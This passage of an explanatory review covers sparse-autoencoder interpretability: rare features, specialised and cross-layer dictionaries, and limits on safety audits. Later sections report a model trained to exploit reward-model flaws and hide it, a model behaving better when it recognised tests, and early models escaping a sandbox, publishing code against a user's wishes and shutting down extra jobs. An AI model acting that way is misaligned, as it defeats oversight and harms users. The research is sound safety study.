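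BeFOND also rescales each latent's updates during training. Under ordinary training, the average update for a feature's direction is roughly proportional to p, the fraction of tokens on which the feature occurs. The Fisher information, which measures how much information the data contain about that direction, is also roughly proportional to p. Dividing the update by the Fisher information cancels p, so the autoencoder no longer has to learn rare features more slowly than common ones.

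On artificial data, BeFOND recovered more of the true features than SAEs with ordinary encoders did, and it was better at detecting rare ones. Its advantage grew as more features shared the same space. Its features also kept improving as the dictionary got wider, while those of the other designs largely levelled off.

BeFOND's results are more direct evidence about rare features than those of the lower-compute designs, but they come from data in which the researchers knew every feature. Nobody has used BeFOND for a search like the one for city and chemical element features in Sonnet. Repeating the calculation for each activation may also use some of the compute that the method saves on text. BeFOND still needs text that contains the rare feature, so researchers have to either select such text or use a very large amount.

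### Choosing text where rare concepts are common

Muhamed and colleagues made specialised SAEs by training ordinary SAEs further on text chosen from one field. For physics, they used a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million related tokens in a large collection of web text.

They compared several ways of searching:

- **Keyword search** ranks documents by the words they share with the sample, giving more weight to unusual words.
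- **Dense retrieval** turns the sample and the documents into vectors and selects the documents with the most similar vectors.
- **Reranking by influence** starts from the results of either search and keeps the passages whose effect on the SAE's weights is most like that of the sample.

All of the methods beat further training on the whole web collection, as measured by how well Gemma 2B predicted physics text when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations. Dense retrieval beat keyword search, which did much worse on physics questions and answers than on papers. Reranking improved the results slightly more. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on papers but worsened them on questions and answers, probably because the SAE was learning the layout of the papers.

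The researchers also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so an SAE can do well while failing on a few unusual tokens. Their alternative, tilted empirical risk minimisation, gives more weight to the tokens with the highest losses. For n tokens with losses L₁ to Lₙ, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{t} \ln \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_i} \right)$$

where t is the tilt. Take two tokens with losses of 1 and 3. With t close to zero, the result is their average, 2. With t = 1 it is 2.43, and with t = 10 it is 2.93, close to the larger loss. Training then concentrates on the token that the SAE reconstructs worst.

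In a test with 64 latents on a tiny model trained on children's stories, the tilted objective lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics papers, it shifted the latents further towards rare tokens than choosing the text alone did. However, the researchers scaled each dictionary's curve to its own total, so this result shows how the mix of tokens changed, not how many more tokens the dictionary covered. The latents also became broader, which makes them better at detecting a concept but worse at controlling it precisely. A token can have a high loss for reasons other than a missing rare feature, such as the dense part of its activation, and the objective would give that token extra weight too.

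The researchers also tried the method on a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. The classifier learned to rely on gender, and its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 24.4%. They then removed gender-related latents from Pythia 70M, the small language model underneath the classifier. To specialise the SAEs, they used just five biographies to find 8 million tokens of related text.

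| Latents removed from | Accuracy over all biographies | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| General SAEs | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Specialised SAEs | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General SAEs, then retraining the classifier | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs, then retraining the classifier | 93.4% | 89.5% |

The specialised SAEs raised the worst group's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but by only half a point after the researchers retrained the classifier. With dictionaries cut to an eighth of their width, they raised it from 48.6% to 78.8% without retraining and from 57.1% to 88.5% with it. Specialising therefore helped most when the general dictionary was missing many relevant latents, which is when researchers would most want to use it.

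These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose which latents to remove using biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession, which nobody would have in the intended use. Gender is also a common concept, so the experiment is better evidence that specialised latents can be useful than that they are rare. The earlier result on rare tokens in physics papers is stronger evidence for coverage, though still indirect.

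Training a separate dictionary for each field could take much less compute. Suppose a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens, and only in a field that makes up 1% of all text. Within that field, it occurs once in a million tokens. If the pattern from Sonnet held there, a dictionary would need about a million live latents instead of 100 million, and by the square law, training it would take a ten-thousandth of the compute. Training a hundred such dictionaries to cover a hundred fields would still take only a hundredth of the compute of the single large dictionary. As in a Switch SAE, this takes less compute because each token passes through only a small part of all the latents, though here people do the routing. Each dictionary again needs its own copies of the common features.

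The drawback is that someone has to choose the fields and supply examples from each. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a poor or unrepresentative sample can make the SAE miss the relevant concepts. Templeton and colleagues had listed the ability to uncover associations nobody predicted as an advantage of dictionary learning. A specialised SAE can still do that within its field, but not for a concept that mostly occurs in text no one thought to include.

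### One dictionary for all layers

Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders reduce the repetition between separate dictionaries for each layer. Each latent belongs to one layer, where it reads from the residual stream, but it can contribute to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output in layer ℓ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} W^{m \to \ell}\, \mathbf{f}^{m}$$

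where **f**ᵐ lists the activities of the latents in layer m, and the matrix W^(m→ℓ) holds the directions that they add to the output in layer ℓ. One latent for Copenhagen can therefore do the work of a whole series. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers give an example in which separate dictionaries produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, and the cross-layer version replaced them all with latents in the first layer.

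Cross-layer transcoders need fewer latents, but each latent takes more compute to train because it needs a separate direction for every layer it can write to. In a model with L layers, this multiplies the decoder's weights by about L/2. The researchers found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer transcoders on some measures and better on others.

They estimated the compute needed for two of Google's open models. For Gemma 2 2B, training 2 million latents on a billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. For Gemma 2 9B, 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,800 hours. That is less than 2% of the compute used to train the model.

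The figure is this low because the dictionary is small. Training a dictionary of a billion latents on the same amount of text per latent would take 40,000 times as much compute, or roughly 700 times what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Code that exploits sparsity, which Anthropic hadn't used, could reduce this by a factor of up to about 21, to about 33 times Gemma's training compute. Sharing latents between layers reduces the compute needed to cover the whole model, but that compute still grows with the square of the number of latents.

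The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers, and Anthropic trained it on about 16 billion tokens. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as Gemma 2 9B, the training would have taken about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 120,000 H100 hours. Haiku's real dimensions are not public, so the true figure could be quite different. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared only about 16 times in the training text.

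On average, 235 latents were active on each token of text, and the reconstructions left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained. For the 18-layer research model, reconstructions with 10 million latents left about 11.5% unexplained. These figures aren't directly comparable to Sonnet's 35%, which is for the residual stream. They also exclude the attention layers, which the transcoder leaves unchanged.

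Small errors add up when the reconstructions replace every MLP at once. The researchers tested the 18-layer model on prompts where it predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the transcoder replacing its MLPs, the model gave the same answer on half of them. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer ran entirely through latents, compared with 37% with separate dictionaries that had the same total number of latents. The share rose as dictionaries grew, with diminishing returns.

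The method can fail on unusual text. Haiku refused a request for malicious software hidden in oddly capitalised and misspelled words, but almost everything the researchers could trace on those words led to unexplained error, so they couldn't see how the model had recognised the request. They attribute the remaining error partly to dictionaries that are too small to have a latent for every concept the model may represent.

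Missing latents also make negative results harder to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the 30-million-latent transcoder to study how Haiku writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems, they found latents for a rhyming word active before Haiku began the line that would end with it. In the others, they couldn't tell whether Haiku hadn't planned the word or the transcoder had no latent for it.

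Larger transcoders split concepts into narrower ones as well as adding new ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers showed that one dictionary can cover a whole model with a manageable amount of computation and a lower error than separate dictionaries of the same size. They didn't measure its coverage of a list of concepts at different frequencies, so their results don't show whether it finds rarer features.

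### The largest dictionaries

In the two and a half years after the Sonnet paper, the published dictionaries described below covered more layers and models, but none had more latents than Anthropic's largest from May 2024.

| Model | Published | Where the latents are | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | One layer | 34 million |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | March 2025 | All layers together | 30 million |
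| GPT-4 | June 2024 | One layer | 16 million |
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | March 2025 | All layers together | 10 million |
| Gemma 3 models | December 2025 | Each of four layers per model | 1 million |

Companies may have trained larger dictionaries without publishing them. The Sonnet dictionary is wider than OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 but had fewer live latents, 11.7 million compared with about 15 million. Even the Sonnet dictionary would have to be about 30 times wider to reach a billion latents.

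## Checking a model for danger with an incomplete dictionary

Missing latents are a bigger problem for showing that Sonnet lacks a dangerous tendency than for showing that it represents a concept. One latent that clearly responds to deception is enough to show that Sonnet represents deception. But a researcher who searches the dictionary and finds no latent for sabotaging code can conclude that Sonnet has no hidden tendency to do so only if they are confident that a latent would have turned up if the tendency existed.

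Suppose a search has probability r of finding a feature if the model has it, and never reports a feature that the model lacks. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the feature exists by 1 − r. The table shows the effect for a researcher who initially gives the feature a 10% chance of existing.

| Chance of finding the feature if it exists | Chance that it exists, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
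| 1% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The 34M dictionary had latents for about 60% of London's boroughs, and Olah's estimate implies that it had found at most 1% of all features. Neither figure applies to every danger, because r, the chance that a search finds a given danger, depends on how common the concept is in the SAE's training text. Deception comes up so often in text that any large dictionary should have latents for it. A secret phrase that switches on harmful behaviour might never occur in the training text, and r would then be close to zero. Low sensitivity, meaning that a latent misses some of the passages it should fire on, reduces r further. If 60% of dangerous concepts have a latent, but each latent fires on only half of the relevant passages, a search that tries one passage per concept will find about 30% of the concepts.

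### A "test set for safety"

In Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for backdoors in code, biological weapons, flattery, manipulation and treacherous turns. They didn't find this surprising, since Sonnet had learned from many stories about betrayal and killer robots. For example, the latent for biding one's time fires strongly on characters waiting for revenge. That is no evidence that Sonnet was biding its time. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

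A latent that fires during a conversation can also be misleading. When the researchers asked Sonnet questions such as "How do you feel?", one of the most active latents was for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warned that this doesn't imply malicious goals, since Sonnet might use the same latent to explain that Anthropic trained it to be harmless.

The team still hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. For that, the latents must keep working on inputs unlike those the SAE was trained on. The researchers were encouraged that latents learned from text also responded to images, and that many responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. The latent for security vulnerabilities, for example, fired on discussions of the subject as well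 as on vulnerable code. If this holds generally, an SAE could learn a latent for a danger from text that discusses it, even if real examples are very rare.

But the paper says it does not show that any of the latents are useful for safety. The team worried that feature splitting could produce misleading results, since the results might change if the SAE grouped narrow concepts about dishonesty differently.

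Some of the team's proposed uses would need far better coverage than others. One proposal was to find which latents must stay inactive to give "high assurance" that Claude will not help anyone make weapons of mass destruction. A single important feature without a latent could undermine that assurance. By contrast, a case study on dishonesty needed only one latent. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet claimed that it had, although its architecture makes forgetting it impossible. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they said they might not have thought to look for.

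### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, just over two weeks before the Sonnet paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper predicted what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted his predictions in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, and Casper judged the results in *EIS XIII* (2024).

| Prediction | Probability | Met |
|---|---|---|
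| 1. People check whether the text that activates a latent looks coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Finetuning through the SAE beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| 5. Running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
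| 7. Finding and fixing a fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| 8. Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks, from high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| 9. Adversarial training that perturbs the latents | 10% | No |
| 10. Making arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen by looking at latents first | 5% | No |

For items such as the sixth and eighth, Casper also wanted SAEs to compete with simpler methods.

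Missing latents would matter most for the seventh item, since an SAE is unlikely to have a latent for something absent from its training data. The eighth would make use of these gaps, because an unusually bad reconstruction of an activation could be a warning even when no latent describes the problem.

Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each prediction it met and subtracting p for each it did not, where p is the prediction's probability. The total was −0.74, because the paper met three predictions and the probabilities add up to 3.74. Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed expectations, but the shortfall is small. If the last seven predictions were independent, the paper had a 33% chance of meeting none of them.

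Casper's broader complaint was that Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked examples instead of showing that SAEs could beat other methods at practical tasks. Casper called the experiments brilliant and thought SAEs might well provide useful clues, but had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the company's approach better than practical safety work did.

Casper also blamed Anthropic's publicity for misleading outsiders. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Commenters replied that this was the firm's fault, as Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done. Casper found this basically fair but thought researchers should word their claims to make them harder to misuse.

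Others defended the paper's aims. One commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run many of the missing experiments but could not test SAEs on a model as large as Sonnet. Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard. Casper asked whether SAEs beat the alternatives, while Anthropic asked whether they work and what they can do.

Mowshowitz expected most of the missing achievements within a year. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* had a deadline of 26 May 2025 and resolved to "no". Its creator presumed that researchers had not reached eight and invited anyone who disagreed to make the case. Reaching eight would have required five of the seven missing achievements, so the market would still have resolved to "no" if researchers had achieved four, which is most of them.

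Two replies to *EIS XIII* concerned coverage and sensitivity more directly. One commenter discussed "enumerative safety", the plan to check a model by confirming that every one of its features is harmless. The commenter thought the results would have to be much more precise to provide more than "a bit or two of evidence" about deception. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. If r is the chance that the check detects deception when it is present, finding nothing provides one bit when r is 50% and two bits when it is 75%, but ten bits would require an r of about 99.9%.

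The other commenter looked at a latent for dangerous AI and found that some highly relevant text activated it only weakly, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology but their own. A detector that responds only to strong activation would miss such text. The commenter worried that latents were not sensitive enough to detect malicious behaviour.

### A planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a hidden objective that its researchers had trained into a model. Four teams took part in this "auditing game", only some of them with access to an SAE. The model exploited flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. The researchers had trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 such flaws. For example, it might make needless film recommendations because the documents claimed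 that reward models favoured them.

The game didn't require full coverage, since one or a few revealing latents could point a team towards the objective. The researchers had also made such latents more likely by including the synthetic documents in the SAE's training data, much as specialised SAEs are trained on text chosen for their subject. But in an ordinary audit, nobody would know which documents to include.

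In a 2025 discussion of SAE research, Sam Marks, one of the game's organisers, noted that semantic search, a much simpler tool that finds text by its meaning, had been a good alternative to the SAE. It had been easier than expected to understand the training data without looking inside the model. But only auditors who have the training data can use semantic search this way.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to resist questioning, automated interrogation almost never got it to reveal its objective. They then used a public SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each latent's activity over many prompts, on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

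One of these latents fired when the model exploited a flaw, such as by giving a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places or encouraging people to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents. But in the original Llama model, the same latent fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning. A researcher searching the latents' descriptions for "reward model" would probably have missed it.

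This shows that a partial dictionary can reveal something useful even if no latent is dedicated to it. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would have succeeded, because Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they recognised the pattern. They did not run a new game and were unsure whether the latent would have led a team to the answer.

### Detectors of harmful intent

When people already know what danger to look for, they can collect examples and train a linear probe instead. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods detected users' harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and new harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of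 words in a harmful text.

The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Detectors using one latent could not fit the training data, and those using about 20 did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The researchers had expected detectors based on a few latents to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because they would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

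The team gave four possible reasons for the shortfall:

- **A complicated concept:** harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle.
- **Imprecise latents:** the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly.
- **Missing latents:** the dictionary may lack important directions, so that the detector has to approximate them with the latents it has.
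- **Accidental patterns:** the dictionary may represent misleading clues as well as it represents harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these contributed. A further test suggests that missing or imprecise latents were among them. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts and by about 0.002 on familiar ones. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so having too few latents to choose from can't explain the drop. The reconstruction must have lost relevant information, but the test doesn't show whether latents were missing or imprecise.

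Marks disagreed that the experiment tested whether SAEs give a complete decomposition. He argued that even if no features were missing, a detector limited to a few latents might not work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but such a large gap implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

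Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept, which differs slightly from the one people used to label the prompts. A probe trained on those labels would then match them better than the latent does, even if the latent represented the model's concept more accurately. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

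The SAEs fell short at detecting harmful intent, even though the task required only good latents for one subject, not a full dictionary. But the linear probe needed thousands of labelled examples. When Templeton and colleagues had made probes from only a few examples each, they could not interpret any of the resulting directions, so SAEs may have an advantage when examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a wide variety of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, latents did better only rarely in that comparison, when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data.

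The DeepMind team did find its SAEs useful for checking the dataset. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions, and corrected the difference. They doubted that they would have noticed it from the probes alone. This kind of discovery needs only one latent, which the researchers don't have to identify in advance. However, Kantamneni and colleagues achieved similar results with simple methods that don't use SAEs.

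After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several. Marks thought that people who had hoped for enumerative safety should probably change their minds substantially, but Marks had never expected interpretability to need such completeness. Marks argued that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, it should already be useful in a vague and approximate form.

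Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most comes from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the user believes, and these often give the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers would need latents for those two mechanisms, but not for everything else the model represents.

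### Assessments before release

Anthropic has used its models' internal features in pre-release safety assessments. These assessments have looked for signs of particular problems, which requires much less coverage than proving that a model has none.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company compared the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, at different stages of training. One concern was that the model might behave well because it recognised it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features related to artificial or test-like situations became active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model less often mentioned being tested and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude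 models.

A few relevant features were enough to show that the model's good test results depended partly on its recognising the tests. Comparing stages of training with an SAE can also point researchers to changes they did not expect. But this comparison can reveal a change only if it affects latents in the dictionary, so a new tendency without a latent could go unnoticed.

In April 2026 Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, about a model much more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods. They used gradients to find the latents that mattered most to the model's behaviour, which included ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, hidden backdoors, and guilt over wrongdoing.

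Some of these helped the researchers interpret incidents they already knew about. Early versions of the model had escaped from a restricted environment, posted internal code publicly against a user's wishes, and shut down more jobs than a user had asked for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools revealed features for concealment and manipulation during such behaviour. Here too, a few latents were enough to raise concern. If none had fired, the model could still have been hiding something, because the dictionary might have had no latent for it or the model might have computed it in another layer.

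Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it was carrying them out. Such analyses can use SAEs or other methods. This conclusion likewise depends on finding a representation, so gaps elsewhere in a dictionary wouldn't undermine it.

A company could learn more from a search that finds nothing if it estimated r directly. It could plant different hidden objectives in many copies of a model and record how often auditors find them. If they found nine in ten, a clean result on the real model would cut the odds of a hidden objective to a tenth of their previous value, provided that real objectives are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues released their model as a testbed for auditing methods and called for more like it, since a success rate based on a single planted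 objective isn't reliable.
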